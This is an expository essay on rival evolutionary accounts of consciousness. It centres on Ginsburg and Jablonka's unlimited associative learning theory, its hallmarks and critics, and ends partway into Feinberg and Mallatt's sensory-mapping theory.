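# Unlimited associative learning and rival accounts of why consciousness evolved

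## What an evolutionary explanation of consciousness has to explain

Consciousness, in its broadest sense, is having any subjective experience, such as seeing red, feeling sick or hearing a door slam. Most biologists assume that some living things have it and others, such as oak trees, do not, and they infer that it appeared at some point in the history of life. Several theories explain its appearance by a useful capacity that came with it. In the best developed of these, the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka propose that this capacity was an open-ended kind of learning by association, which they call unlimited associative learning. They date its first appearance to the Cambrian period, roughly half a billion years ago. Other theorists propose that the capacity was mapping the senses in the brain, feeling bodily needs such as thirst, selecting actions,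 or modelling oneself and others.

### Experience and access

Much of this literature borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (Block, 1994) describes phenomenal consciousness as experience itself, and says there is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state. Block admits that he cannot define it without using synonyms and can only point to examples, such as tasting something or having a pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

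Suppose someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along, but it became available for her to think about, mention or act on only at noon. He concedes that this reading rests on introspection. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that the case separates the two kinds of consciousness. A sceptic can say that the noise was available to her before noon but she had not used it, or that she did not experience it until she noticed it.

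The evolutionary puzzle is mainly about phenomenal consciousness, which many authors call sentience or just consciousness. Access consciousness poses no comparable problem, because information that an animal can use to decide what to do is useful by definition.

People most often confuse the two when they discuss blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, often have a region of the visual field in which they report seeing nothing. Some of them can still guess, well above chance, whether a line in that region is vertical or horizontal, or which way something moved. They may also shape the hand correctly when asked to grasp an object there. But they do not use the information unprompted. Several philosophers and psychologists concluded that consciousness must have the function of making information available for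 reasoning and action, since these patients lack both the consciousness and the availability in the blind region.

Block objects that blindsight patients lack access as well as experience, so the failure may lie only in the mechanisms of access. The missing experience may still cause the missing access, but evidence from these patients does not establish that it does. Block also warns against inferring a function from the effects of a loss. Martians who vaporise a drinking fountain in the Pentagon, and then see everyone come out to look at the spurting pipes, might conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices. The description of the patients is also disputed. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, interpreted their experiments on a single patient, GR, as suggesting severely degraded conscious vision rather than unconscious vision.

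### When, in which animals, how, and what for

"Why did consciousness evolve?" is several questions. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025), which introduces a Royal Society theme issue on the subject, recommends the scheme that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen devised for animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a trait, what the trait is for, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual. Individual development plays little part in theories of the origin of consciousness, and the question of how it evolved can be split in two. An evolutionary explanation therefore has to establish when consciousness arose, in which animals, by what mechanism, and what it did for them.

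A trait can appear before it takes on a particular function and remain after losing it, as the editors illustrate with feathers. Fossils show feathers on dinosaurs that did not fly, so the first feathers cannot be used to date the origin of flight. Ostriches have kept their feathers but lost flight, and may now use them for display or temperature control. Consciousness could have a similar history. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dolega and colleagues (2025) argue that experience began as a signal of how good or bad a state was for survival, and later became separated from that function as animals began to pursue pleasant feelings for their own sake.

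Still, answering one question narrows the possible answers to the rest. If consciousness depends on the neocortex, a layered tissue that only mammals have, then birds and fish are not conscious and consciousness evolved fairly recently. If the brainstem and basal forebrain are enough, then most or all vertebrates are conscious, and consciousness may be as old as vertebrates.

Theorists disagree about what consciousness is for, and even about whether its function concerns the future, the present or the past. Fitch and colleagues classify Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory as prospective, because learning prepares an animal for the future. Other theorists hold that experience lets an animal decide what to do in the moment, for instance by comparing hunger, thirst and fear on a single scale. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that consciousness works retrospectively, combining recent events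 into a coherent present. The editors expect several of these ideas to be right about different facets of consciousness.

The evidence on dates and distribution comes mostly from four groups of animals:

- vertebrates: fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals
- arthropods: insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives
- molluscs: snails and clams, and also the cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid
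- cnidarians: jellyfish, corals and sea anemones

Cnidarians branched off before vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs separated. Cnidarian nerve cells form nets, with some local concentrations but no central brain. Vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs are all bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side and a front and a back end. The bilaterian line split early, with vertebrates on one branch and arthropods and molluscs on the other, so an octopus is more closely related to a bee than to a fish. The last common ancestor of all three groups lived before the Cambrian. Zoologists often picture it as small and wormlike, but disagree about how complex its nervous system was. If bees, octopuses and fish are all conscious, either that ancestor already was or consciousness arose more than once.

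The Cambrian period lasted from about 539 to 487 million years ago. Most major animal groups first appear clearly in its rocks, many within the first 25 million years or so. Palaeontologists call this the Cambrian explosion and still argue about its causes.

### Pain and the learning that follows it

Many proposals depend on associative learning, which is learning that one stimulus or action predicts another event. Psychologists distinguish two basic forms. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another, regardless of what the animal does. For example, a dog whose dinner always follows the rattle of a tin begins to salivate at the rattle. In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns what its own actions bring about, so a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often. A child who burns a finger on a stove and afterwards keeps away has probably learned both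 that the sight of the stove signals pain, through classical conditioning, and that keeping away prevents it, through instrumental conditioning.

An evolutionary explanation of pain has to explain why people who touch a hot stove avoid it on later days. The reflex that jerks the hand back does not show what the pain contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that, in extreme cases, people withdraw the hand before they feel anything. Writers on evolution often fail to distinguish three claims about the later avoidance.

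One possibility is that when a child burns a finger on a stove, the pain causes the learning. The damage sets off nerve signals, the signals produce a feeling, and the feeling leads the child to avoid the stove. Without the feeling, but with everything else unchanged, the child would go back and burn another finger. Selection would weed out a mutation with that effect. Consciousness could disappear and the avoidance remain only if a substitute evolved. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) distinguish a strong claim, that no substitute is possible, from a weak one, that organisms of the kind that evolved on Earth cannot manage without consciousness. They compare the weak claim with the role of DNA: some other molecule might have carried heredity, but living things on Earth need DNA. Block makes much the same point with a computer that runs on water. An electrical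 computer might do the same calculations without water, but that would not mean the water in the first computer does nothing.

A different claim is that the processes behind the learning constitute the pain, as moving molecules constitute the heat of a gas. A mutation could not then remove the pain and leave those processes intact, and selection for the processes would have been selection for the pain. Whether some other mechanism could produce the same avoidance without pain depends on how finely one describes the processes. A different mechanism might do so if pain is one particular kind of neural activity, but not if pain is a role, such as registering damage in a way that lets the whole animal learn from it, because any mechanism that fills that role involves pain.

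Or the pain may be a by-product that accompanies the learning and adds nothing to it. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such traits spandrels, after the spaces that arches leave beneath a dome. Robinson and colleagues give the example of the eye's blind spot, which exists because the optic nerve has to leave through the retina. On this account, avoidance would continue unchanged if the pain vanished. Selection would not preserve the pain, and whether it lasted would depend on how firmly the laws of nature tie it to the neural activity that produces the avoidance. All three claims are therefore compatible with finding that consciousness and some form of learning occur in exactly the same animals.

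A by-product can still have effects. The blind spot has some, though they are useless, and reading, which Gould thought was a by-product of a large brain, is useful. Epiphenomenalism is the stronger view that experiences have no physical effects. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared experiences to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. Critics object that natural selection could not have produced something with no physical effects. Epiphenomenalists reply that selection favoured the neural events that cause behaviour, and that those same events also cause experiences.

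William James raised a harder difficulty in 1879. If feelings have no effects, it is odd that burns hurt and meals please, rather than the reverse. On the epiphenomenalist view, a creature that enjoyed burns would avoid stoves as reliably as one that found burns painful, so selection could not have matched bad feelings to harmful things. Epiphenomenalists can reply that the brain has a reward system, whose activity leads animals to repeat what they have just done, and that "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling this activity causes. This guarantees that pleasure goes with what animals repeat, but largely by stipulating what the word refers to. Anyone who thinks that agony has a character of its own, apart from the behaviour that goes with it, will still want to know why the system produces this feeling and not another. James's argument counts against epiphenomenalism, but it does not help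 to choose between cause and constitution.

In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) considers a milder by-product view, in which the advantage comes from valence, the positive or negative value that a state has for an organism. Perhaps the badness of a burn steers a child's behavior and the felt quality merely accompanies it. Experience would then be adaptive only if it and valence were parts of a single trait, and biologists have no agreed rule for deciding where one mental trait ends and another begins.

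Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, argued that consciousness is unlikely to be a by-product. They reasoned that experience combines several senses into a unified whole, and that machinery with many co-operating parts, like that of the eye, seldom arises without selection. Robinson and colleagues answer that unconscious processes may do the unifying while experience merely accompanies them. Mikhalevich notes that a trait is usually presumed to be an adaptation because it is complex or costly, and she sees no independent evidence yet that consciousness is either.

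### Zombies and natural selection

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it flinches, says "ouch" and keeps away from the stove the next day. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) defended conscious inessentialism, the thesis that any intelligent activity people perform with consciousness could in principle be performed without it. This thesis makes zombies seem possible.

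This is a problem for an evolutionary theory of consciousness. If some animals in an ancestral population were conscious and the rest were zombies, the zombies would by definition feed, flee and mate in the same way as the conscious animals. If their brains also used the same amount of energy, the two groups would on average leave equal numbers of offspring. Consciousness might spread through such a population by chance, but selection could not favour it, because selection works only through differences in survival and reproduction.

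Fitch and colleagues reply that if experience has any function that nothing else in the animal duplicates, an animal without experience will fail at that function, and its behaviour will show the failure. If learning to avoid harm requires pain to hurt, for example, the supposed zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove and cry out convincingly, but then touch the stove again, so it would not be a zombie. Fitch and colleagues grant that believers in zombies may accuse them of begging the question, since the thought experiment was meant to show that experience is independent of behaviour. Their defence relies partly on the expectation that science will explain experience as it explained life. Life also seemed to need a divine spark until biologists explained it as a set of physical processes.

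Perhaps only a conscious creature could do what conscious animals do, but an evolutionary theory does not strictly need to show this. Selection works on the variants that actually arise, and the mere possibility of a zombie is no evidence that one ever competed with a conscious animal. If experience is how real nervous systems do some job, selection could have favoured it even though a different sort of creature might do the job without it. Polger (2000), in *Zombies explained*, argued that the possibility of zombies does not make consciousness epiphenomenal.

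A theorist has to show that some useful capacity in real animals depends on experience. Robinson and colleagues doubt that anyone has done so, since people perform many mental functions unconsciously. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) assume as a working hypothesis that consciousness has a function, because this yields predictions that researchers can test across species and stages of development. Mikhalevich would rather ask how consciousness evolved and leave open whether it had a function. Even if consciousness has a function, learning to associate a rattle with dinner seems too simple to require experience, so Ginsburg and Jablonka base their case on a much more demanding kind of learning.

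## Unlimited associative learning as the mark of consciousness

Ginsburg and Jablonka (2007) at first proposed, in *The Transition to Experiencing*, that basic consciousness arose when animals became capable of ordinary associative learning. In the first part of the paper, they suggested that earlier animals similar to today's jellyfish had a few lasting sensory states, but that these had no function and did not motivate the animals to do anything. Three years later, in *Experiencing*, they still used associative learning as their criterion, provided that the animal also had a highly interconnected central nervous system.

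Some associative learning seems to need no consciousness, however. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2019), describes experiments in which rats with a severed spinal cord learned to avoid shocks to their legs, although no signal from the legs could reach the brain. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, had already proposed a stricter mark of consciousness, unlimited associative learning (UAL), which is open-ended learning about complex and unfamiliar things. Ginsburg and Jablonka's book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019) gives the theory in full. Birch reviewed the book, found the evidence inconclusive, and then joined Ginsburg and Jablonka in writing a shorter version of the theory with explicit predictions.

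### A marker for the origin of life

The method comes from research on the origin of life. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but most accept much the same list of capacities that would together be enough for it. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti named eight: maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating the interior, growth, reproduction and death. He also designed the chemoton, a minimal system that would have all eight. Its metabolism, membrane and information-carrying system depend on one another.

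Gánti then looked for a single capacity that could not have existed without living things that had all eight. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to found lineages that vary in open-ended ways, and the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed the idea. DNA gives all life on Earth this ability. "Unlimited" here means that the possible forms, even if finite in number, are too many for real lineages to try out in a time as long as the age of the universe.

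Ginsburg and Jablonka call such a capacity a transition marker, because its presence shows that an evolutionary transition is complete. A marker gives a latest possible date for the transition. For example, if unlimited heredity existed by a certain time, life had begun by then. Language could be a marker of consciousness, but it would not help date its origin, since it is widely accepted that consciousness is older than language. A useful marker of consciousness has to be simple enough for many animals to have, but demanding enough that no animal could have evolved it without being conscious.

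Viruses look like a counterexample to Gánti's marker, because they have open-ended heredity but many biologists do not count them as alive. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, reply that viruses depend on living hosts, so there could never have been a world with viruses and no life. They make the same argument about artificial intelligence, whose learning would derive from that of its conscious designers.

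The comparison with life explains the method but does little to support the theory. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, doubt that an abstract similarity between the two transitions can establish anything specific about consciousness. They also point out that nobody has an independent way to check which animals are conscious. A biologist can confirm that a bacterium, which has unlimited heredity, is alive by watching it feed, grow and divide, but has no comparable way to confirm that a fish has experiences. The theory therefore depends heavily on its list of capacities that are supposed to be enough for consciousness.

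### The eight hallmarks

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka call the capacities on this list the hallmarks of consciousness. Suppose a dog is watching a vet, who wears a green coat and smells of disinfectant. The hallmarks are:

- **Global accessibility and broadcast:** what the dog sees, remembers and dislikes comes together, and the result goes back out to many systems in its brain.
- **Binding and differentiation:** the dog perceives one man, but can still tell his coat from his smell.
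- **Selective attention and exclusion:** the man stands out and the wallpaper does not.
- **Intentionality:** the dog has states that represent the world and its own body.
- **Integration over time:** the dog perceives the man's approach as one event and not as a series of snapshots.
- **An evaluative system:** things matter to the dog as good or bad.
- **Agency and embodiment:** the dog controls its body in pursuit of goals.
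- **A self/other distinction:** when the dog turns its head and the view shifts, it does not react as if the room had moved.

The theorists claim that having all eight hallmarks is sufficient for consciousness, but not necessary. This is weaker than the position of the 2016 paper, which listed seven hallmarks and described each as necessary. The weaker claim is easier to accept, because even a panpsychist, who believes that all matter has some experience, can agree that an animal with all eight is conscious.

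The claim is also limited to living organisms under the actual laws of nature. Zombies are therefore no objection, since they only have to be imaginable, not possible under those laws. Bronfman and colleagues note that hormones, the immune system and bioelectric fields help unify an animal's body, and they leave open whether an artificial system without these would be conscious.

### Five features of unlimited learning

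The theorists next look for one ability that requires all the hallmarks. They propose UAL, and the same dog can illustrate the five features it has in Birch and colleagues' version.

- **Compound stimuli:** the dog learns that a green coat together with a smell of disinfectant means an injection, whatever the coat or the smell means alone.
- **Novel stimuli:** the dog has no inborn reaction to this combination and has learned nothing about it before.
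- **Second-order conditioning:** having learned to fear the vet, the dog learns to fear the van that brings him, even if it only sees the van on days when he gives no injection.
- **Trace conditioning:** the doorbell stops ringing some time before the injection, but the dog still learns that the bell predicts it.
- **Flexible values:** if the vet starts to bring liver instead of needles, the dog soon welcomes him.

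Experimenters can test whether an animal's values are flexible by making a reward unattractive. For example, they may teach a rat to press a lever for a food, make the rat ill after it eats that food elsewhere, and then see whether it presses the lever less.

The list has changed over the years. The 2019 book names only compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, keep all five features but treat learning about novel compounds as one ability and put second-order conditioning in a broader group with generalisation and category formation. They credit an animal with UAL only if it has the whole set.

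### Why adding up separate values is not enough

Limited associative learning works with simple stimuli or a small set of possible links. The sea slug *Aplysia* can strengthen or weaken existing links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes, but Bronfman and colleagues do not think it can form links to new ones. They add that nobody has shown the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* learning about a compound stimulus as a whole. It seems to learn about each part separately.

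A standard rule for learning of this kind, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, shows what such an animal would miss:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is how strongly a stimulus leads the animal to expect a reward, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the highest value of V the reward can support, and it is zero if no reward comes. ΣV is the sum of V for all the stimuli present. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the stimulus is and on the reward. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected.

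Suppose food follows a light, with λ = 1 and αβ = 0.2. The light's value rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488. The steps shrink as the food becomes less surprising. If a tone is added to the light after the light's value reaches 1, the animal learns nothing about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and the error is zero. Psychologists call this blocking and have found it in many experiments.

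The rule fails on negative patterning, a task in which food follows the light alone and the tone alone, but not the two together. The animal would need to assign a value of 1 to the light, 1 to the tone and 0 to the pair, which is impossible if the pair's value is the sum of the other two.

More practice does not help. If both values have reached 1, the first unrewarded pair produces an error of −2, and each value falls by 0.4. The next trial with the light alone partly restores the light's value. If the three kinds of trial are equally common and the learning rates are small and equal, the values settle at about one third each. The total for the pair is then about two thirds, so the animal expects food more strongly from the pair, which is never rewarded, than from either stimulus alone.

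The animal can solve the task if it also represents the light and tone together, using a representation that is active only when both are present and has its own value. If this compound has a value of −2, the pair has the correct total, 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Bronfman and colleagues illustrate compound learning with the reverse task, in which only the combination brings a reward. This is a weaker test because an animal could get every trial right without representing the compound. The separate values again settle at about one third each, or two thirds for the pair, so the animal need only respond when the total is above one half.

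One extra representation does not make learning open-ended, though. Suppose an animal can distinguish ten features of an object, such as its colour, size and smell, and each feature can take five values. There are then 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. An animal that learns the worth of each value separately and adds them up has to store only 50 numbers. It can react to objects it has never met, but it cannot learn that one combination is worth more or less than the sum of its parts. UAL would let it learn about any combination individually. At one a minute, day and night, learning them all would take more than 18 years. Second-order conditioning could then link about 95 trillion ordered pairs of combinations.

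None of this arithmetic refers to experience. A network with three adjustable values can solve negative patterning, but few people would call it conscious. The case for consciousness therefore depends on what an animal's nervous system needs in order to do all five kinds of learning.

### From the learning to the hallmarks

Birch and colleagues and Jablonka and Ginsburg connect the features of UAL to the hallmarks in roughly this way:

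| Feature of the learning | Hallmarks it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Binding, global accessibility, selective attention | The animal has to combine features, often from several senses, and pick out the result from the background |
| Novel stimuli | Intentionality | The animal has to represent the stimulus in order to store a link to it |
| Second-order conditioning | Evaluative system, global accessibility, integration over time | A stimulus with learned value has to act as a reward or punishment in further learning, and links have to form chains |
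| Trace conditioning | Integration over time | The animal has to hold on to a signal that has ended |
| Flexible values | Evaluative system, self/other distinction | The animal has to revise values and set priorities from its own changing position |
| Any of these, when the animal learns about its own actions | Agency and embodiment, self/other distinction | The animal has to select actions and separate their effects from other events |

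If these links hold, a living organism with UAL has all eight hallmarks. If the hallmarks are enough for consciousness, the organism is conscious, and consciousness had evolved by the time UAL first appeared. The theorists therefore attribute consciousness to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives. UAL is only a positive marker, so an animal without it may still be conscious, perhaps in a simpler way. The theorists also expect some borderline cases, as there are for life.

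The argument is weakest in its use of the word "basic". Birch and colleagues argue that UAL requires "some basic form" of each hallmark, but a basic form can be very simple. Bronfman and colleagues describe how sea slugs and roundworms deal with the effects of their own movements. When the nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy that stops the movement from setting off a reflex. This looks like a basic self/other distinction, yet the theorists do not credit these animals with UAL.

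The philosophers Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers raised a similar objection. They argued that even if everyone agreed that the human versions of the hallmarks were enough for consciousness, they would not agree on how far each hallmark could be simplified before consciousness disappeared. In *The learning‑consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) reply that what remains is still enough without language, inner speech, mental imagery, rational planning or the ability to understand other minds. They point out that people who have recovered from aphasia, a loss of language, report that they were conscious without it, and that some people have no mental imagery.

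These cases are good evidence that consciousness does not require language or imagery. They are weaker evidence that it would survive losing every ability on the list at once, because each of these people lacked one ability and kept most of the rest of a human mind.

Other philosophers think the list leaves out something essential. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the organism represents itself as being in that state. Birch and colleagues ask what would happen if someone saw a blue sky but thought she was seeing a red one. If she experiences blue, the thought seems to contribute nothing. If she experiences red, experience should be only as detailed as thought, but people can see far more shades than they have concepts for. They admit that one version of the theory avoids this problem by treating the higher-order state as a tag that marks a perception as reliable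 without changing its content.

Ginsburg and Jablonka's view is closest to constitution, one of the three claims about the burned finger. Jablonka and Ginsburg write that the processes behind the hallmarks, acting together, constitute minimal experience, but they do not identify experience with the learning itself. Bronfman and colleagues compare unlimited associative learning to the copying of DNA, which is not itself alive but needs a living cell to sustain it.

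### A central association unit

Critics also complained that the hallmarks had little to do with one another. Birch and colleagues responded with a minimal architecture that would connect them. Its four specialised units, for sensing, movement, memory and value, each have two-way connections to a central association unit.

Bronfman and colleagues describe an animal that comes across a hard black ball and then finds food. The sensory unit combines the ball's colour, shape and feel into one compound, using expectations from memory to interpret the incoming signals. The food activates the value unit, whose response depends on the state of the body. Water, for example, is a stronger reward for a thirsty animal than for one that has drunk its fill. The association unit combines these signals and calculates the prediction error. If the food was unexpected, the link between the ball and the animal's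 response to it strengthens, and the memory unit stores the compound. The next time the animal meets the ball, it is ready to respond before any food appears.

The units are functions and need not be separate parts of the brain. In insects, for example, a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies recognise compound smells and also store memories of them.

This architecture closely resembles a global workspace, in which selected information reaches many specialised processes at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that information is conscious when it is in such a workspace, while many separate processes work unconsciously in parallel. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections across the human cortex. In their model, a signal that enters the workspace sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity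 that suppresses competing signals.

Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, compare unlimited associative learning with the global neuronal workspace theory. Both theories include units for perception, movement, memory and value, but Dehaene and Changeux add a dedicated network for attention. Ginsburg and Jablonka think a simple conscious animal does not need one, because activity in one part of a network can suppress activity in another. They also do not tie consciousness to the cortex. Zacks and Jablonka suggest that in early jawed fish the forerunner of the hippocampus, a structure that mammals need for remembering events, served as both the memory unit and the workspace.

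The resemblance helps the theory, since many researchers already accept the global workspace. But the main dispute about the global workspace then applies to this theory too. A workspace makes information available for memory, decisions and action, which is access consciousness in Block's sense. Those who doubt that this explains why there is also experience will have the same doubt about the central association unit.

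### Why infants can be conscious first

Newborn babies do not show UAL, because much of it relies on memories that take time to build up. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, they are nevertheless conscious and can feel hunger, for example. Babies are born with working brains whose architecture evolved through selection for UAL, and the activity of such a brain is enough for experience. UAL therefore marks when consciousness arose in evolution rather than when it begins in a child.

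Bronfman and colleagues compare a baby to a cell that has lost its nucleus. The cell no longer has a system of unlimited heredity, but it is still alive because most of its other systems are working. They make the same comparison for children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cerebral hemispheres and may be incapable of UAL.

The architecture can also explain why people feel responses that don't require feeling. The spinal cord can produce a knee jerk without the brain, as it does in people whose spinal cord has been cut. Everyone else feels the jerk because signals from the knee also reach a brain capable of UAL.

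The exception for infants is reasonable, but it means that consciousness depends on the architecture, and learning is only evidence that the architecture is present. Judging whether a newborn or a fetus is conscious requires knowing which parts of the architecture must be working, and tests of learning in adult animals cannot show which parts those are.

### Whether the five features belong together

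Birch and colleagues predict that the five features of UAL form a natural cluster, meaning that they share mechanisms and tend to occur together. UAL would be an odd marker of consciousness if the features were unrelated skills.

Part of their reasoning concerns pattern completion, in which an animal perceives part of a familiar pattern and recalls the rest. A rabbit that sees a fox's ears above the grass may recall the whole fox. This links one stimulus to another, and if the rabbit has learned that foxes are dangerous, anything it then learns to associate with the ears gets its value indirectly, as in second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, an animal has to keep one in mind while it examines the other, an ability that trace conditioning also requires. And since a predator can suddenly appear at a good feeding place, these abilities would be of little use if the animal could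 not quickly revise the values it had learned.

The prediction has three parts. As a young animal develops, gaining one feature should help it gain others. A species with one feature should be more likely to have the rest, though there may be exceptions. Brain damage that impairs one feature should impair the others to some extent, while limited learning may survive. Damage to the hippocampus, for instance, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. If the prediction is right, this damage should also impair second-order conditioning and learning about novel compounds.

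Evidence from brain damage would probably be the most informative. Larger or more complex brains might improve many kinds of learning at once, so the features could occur in the same species without sharing a particular mechanism. That explanation would be harder to defend if damage to one structure impaired all five features but left simpler learning intact.

The prediction matters because researchers have usually tested the features one at a time. Honeybees can learn about novel visual compounds, and they can do second-order conditioning with smells. But Birch noted in 2019 that nobody had tested bees for second-order conditioning with novel compound stimuli, which the book's definition of UAL required. If the features cluster, the separate results make it more likely that bees have the whole set. Otherwise, success on one test is little evidence of success on the others. The link to consciousness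 needs separate evidence, from tests of whether people can learn in these ways about things they do not consciously perceive.

### What the learning is for, and what it costs

Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that if UAL marks consciousness, its advantages are also functions of consciousness. They list eight:

- telling complex patterns apart and choosing between them, as when a bird compares two songs
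- recalling a whole scene from part of it, so as to predict what comes next
- using memories of past actions, together with the present state of the body, to decide what to do
- keeping a perception or a plan in mind after the stimulus has gone
- changing values and priorities as conditions change
- making educated guesses about new situations
- building up learned social signals and activities over a lifetime
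- coordinating perception and action from a single point of view

They say that together these abilities give an animal a new kind of goal, which is to satisfy felt needs. In the same paper, they add that the choices of conscious animals have shaped the evolution of other species, a process they call mental selection.

Learning so readily has a drawback, which the theorists call over-learning. An animal that completes patterns from fragments will often be wrong. The vibrations a predator makes may also come from a harmless animal. Fleeing from a harmless animal is less damaging than ignoring a predator, so selection favours animals that flee too often. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. If being caught were a hundred times as damaging as running away, an animal would do best to run whenever the chance of a predator was above one per cent, and up to 99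 of every 100 escapes could be false alarms.

Each false alarm causes stress, which uses energy and makes disease more likely. Birch and colleagues therefore expect selection to have favoured ways of limiting the damage. One is active forgetting, in which the brain removes or weakens memories instead of failing to keep them. Others would shorten the stress response or stop its effects from passing to offspring. Birch and colleagues predict that the genes involved in active forgetting evolved together with those involved in UAL. Jablonka and Ginsburg also infer that excessive suffering was worst in the first conscious animals.

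The biologist Jon Mallatt doubted that anyone could test these ideas about stress and forgetting, while Birch and colleagues thought that comparing genes across species would make a test possible. Even a clear result would mainly concern learning, because genes for learning and forgetting could have evolved together whether or not the animals felt anything.

Ginsburg and Jablonka do not always make clear whether they think selection for UAL produced consciousness or an architecture already sufficient for consciousness made UAL possible. Browning and Veit noticed both ideas in the book. UAL would be a marker of consciousness either way, but the advantages of open-ended learning would explain why consciousness evolved only if selection for UAL produced it. Jablonka and Ginsburg clearly take that position in their 2025 paper.

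The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, agrees that the hallmarks were important in the evolution of consciousness but suspects that UAL had a more limited role. An animal that moves quickly causes many rapid changes in what it senses, and it has to distinguish these from events in the world to act at all, whether or not it learns. Birch and colleagues reply that selection for UAL at least partly drove the evolution of the hallmarks, including attention and binding, which animals could then use for other purposes. But capacities that first evolved to guide movement could equally have made open-ended learning possible later.

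## Mapped senses and world models as the origin of consciousness

The neurologist and psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt trace consciousness to perception rather than learning. In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (2013), they objected to Ginsburg and Jablonka's original criterion, ordinary associative learning, because worms and sea slugs meet it, though their nervous systems seem too simple for experience. Computers can learn too. Feinberg and Mallatt proposed instead that an animal is conscious if its brain maps the world and the body in detail and combines these maps at several successive levels. They call their theory neurobiological naturalism.

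### Why distance senses need maps

A fish that feels a bite on its tail can react without knowing much about its surroundings, because the nerve that fires comes from the tail. Reacting to a pike two metres away is harder, because light from the pike enters the fish's eyes along with light from weeds, stones and other fish, and any one retinal cell may respond to all of these in turn. To flee in the right direction, the fish has to work out what is out there, and where, from the pattern across many cells. Sounds and smells also come from things not touching the body.

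In *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021), Mallatt argues that brain maps evolved because they let animals pinpoint things in space. In *Subjectivity “Demystified”* (2019), Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that this ability became urgently needed when animals first began to hunt one another. Sharp distance senses would have helped animals catch prey or escape predators, and detailed images would also have helped them find their way around.

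In a topographic map, neighbouring cells in the brain respond to neighbouring points on the retina or the skin. The map can be badly distorted, as in the human cortex, which gives far more space to the fingertips than to the back. Maps for hearing are ordered by pitch. Maps for smell have no spatial order at some levels, where each odour activates its own pattern of cells. Feinberg and Mallatt call all of these isomorphic maps.

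### From the retina to an image

Suppose someone sees a wasp on a windowsill. Light from the wasp activates receptors in the retina, which pass signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells. Active cells inhibit their neighbours, which sharpens the wasp's outline. The ganglion cells send the signals to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to the primary visual cortex. At every stage, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene. Association areas then combine these signals with those from other senses, such as hearing if the wasp is buzzing, and higher levels send signals back to lower ones. Meanwhile, the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, keeps the brain alert and helps direct attention.

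Feinberg and Mallatt think that the image people experience emerges at the higher levels. In fish and amphibians, they place it in the optic tectum, a layered structure in the midbrain. The tectum's maps for vision, hearing and touch lie over one another, so a splash and a flash from the same direction activate the same part of the tectum, and its output turns the eyes and body that way. In goldfish and zebrafish, visual signals do not seem to reach the counterpart of the mammalian cortex. Smell is an exception, because all vertebrates process it in the forebrain. Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that the main centre for the other senses gradually moved from the tectum to the forebrain between about 350 and 180 million years ago, separately in the ancestors of mammals and in those of reptiles and birds.

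The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The neural mechanics of sensory consciousness* (2016) reports that Feinberg and Mallatt, in their first book, tentatively set a minimum number of levels for an image. The minimum is five for vision and perhaps only three for the other senses, with four as a rough average. They want a minimum because the lower levels of a sensory pathway can drive reflexes without any experience. The count depends on what qualifies as a level. If every cell type in the chain counts, the human visual cortex is the fifth level and the fish tectum only the fourth, so fish would reach five only through further steps inside the tectum. Nothing known about the fourth or fifth level explains why experience should begin there.

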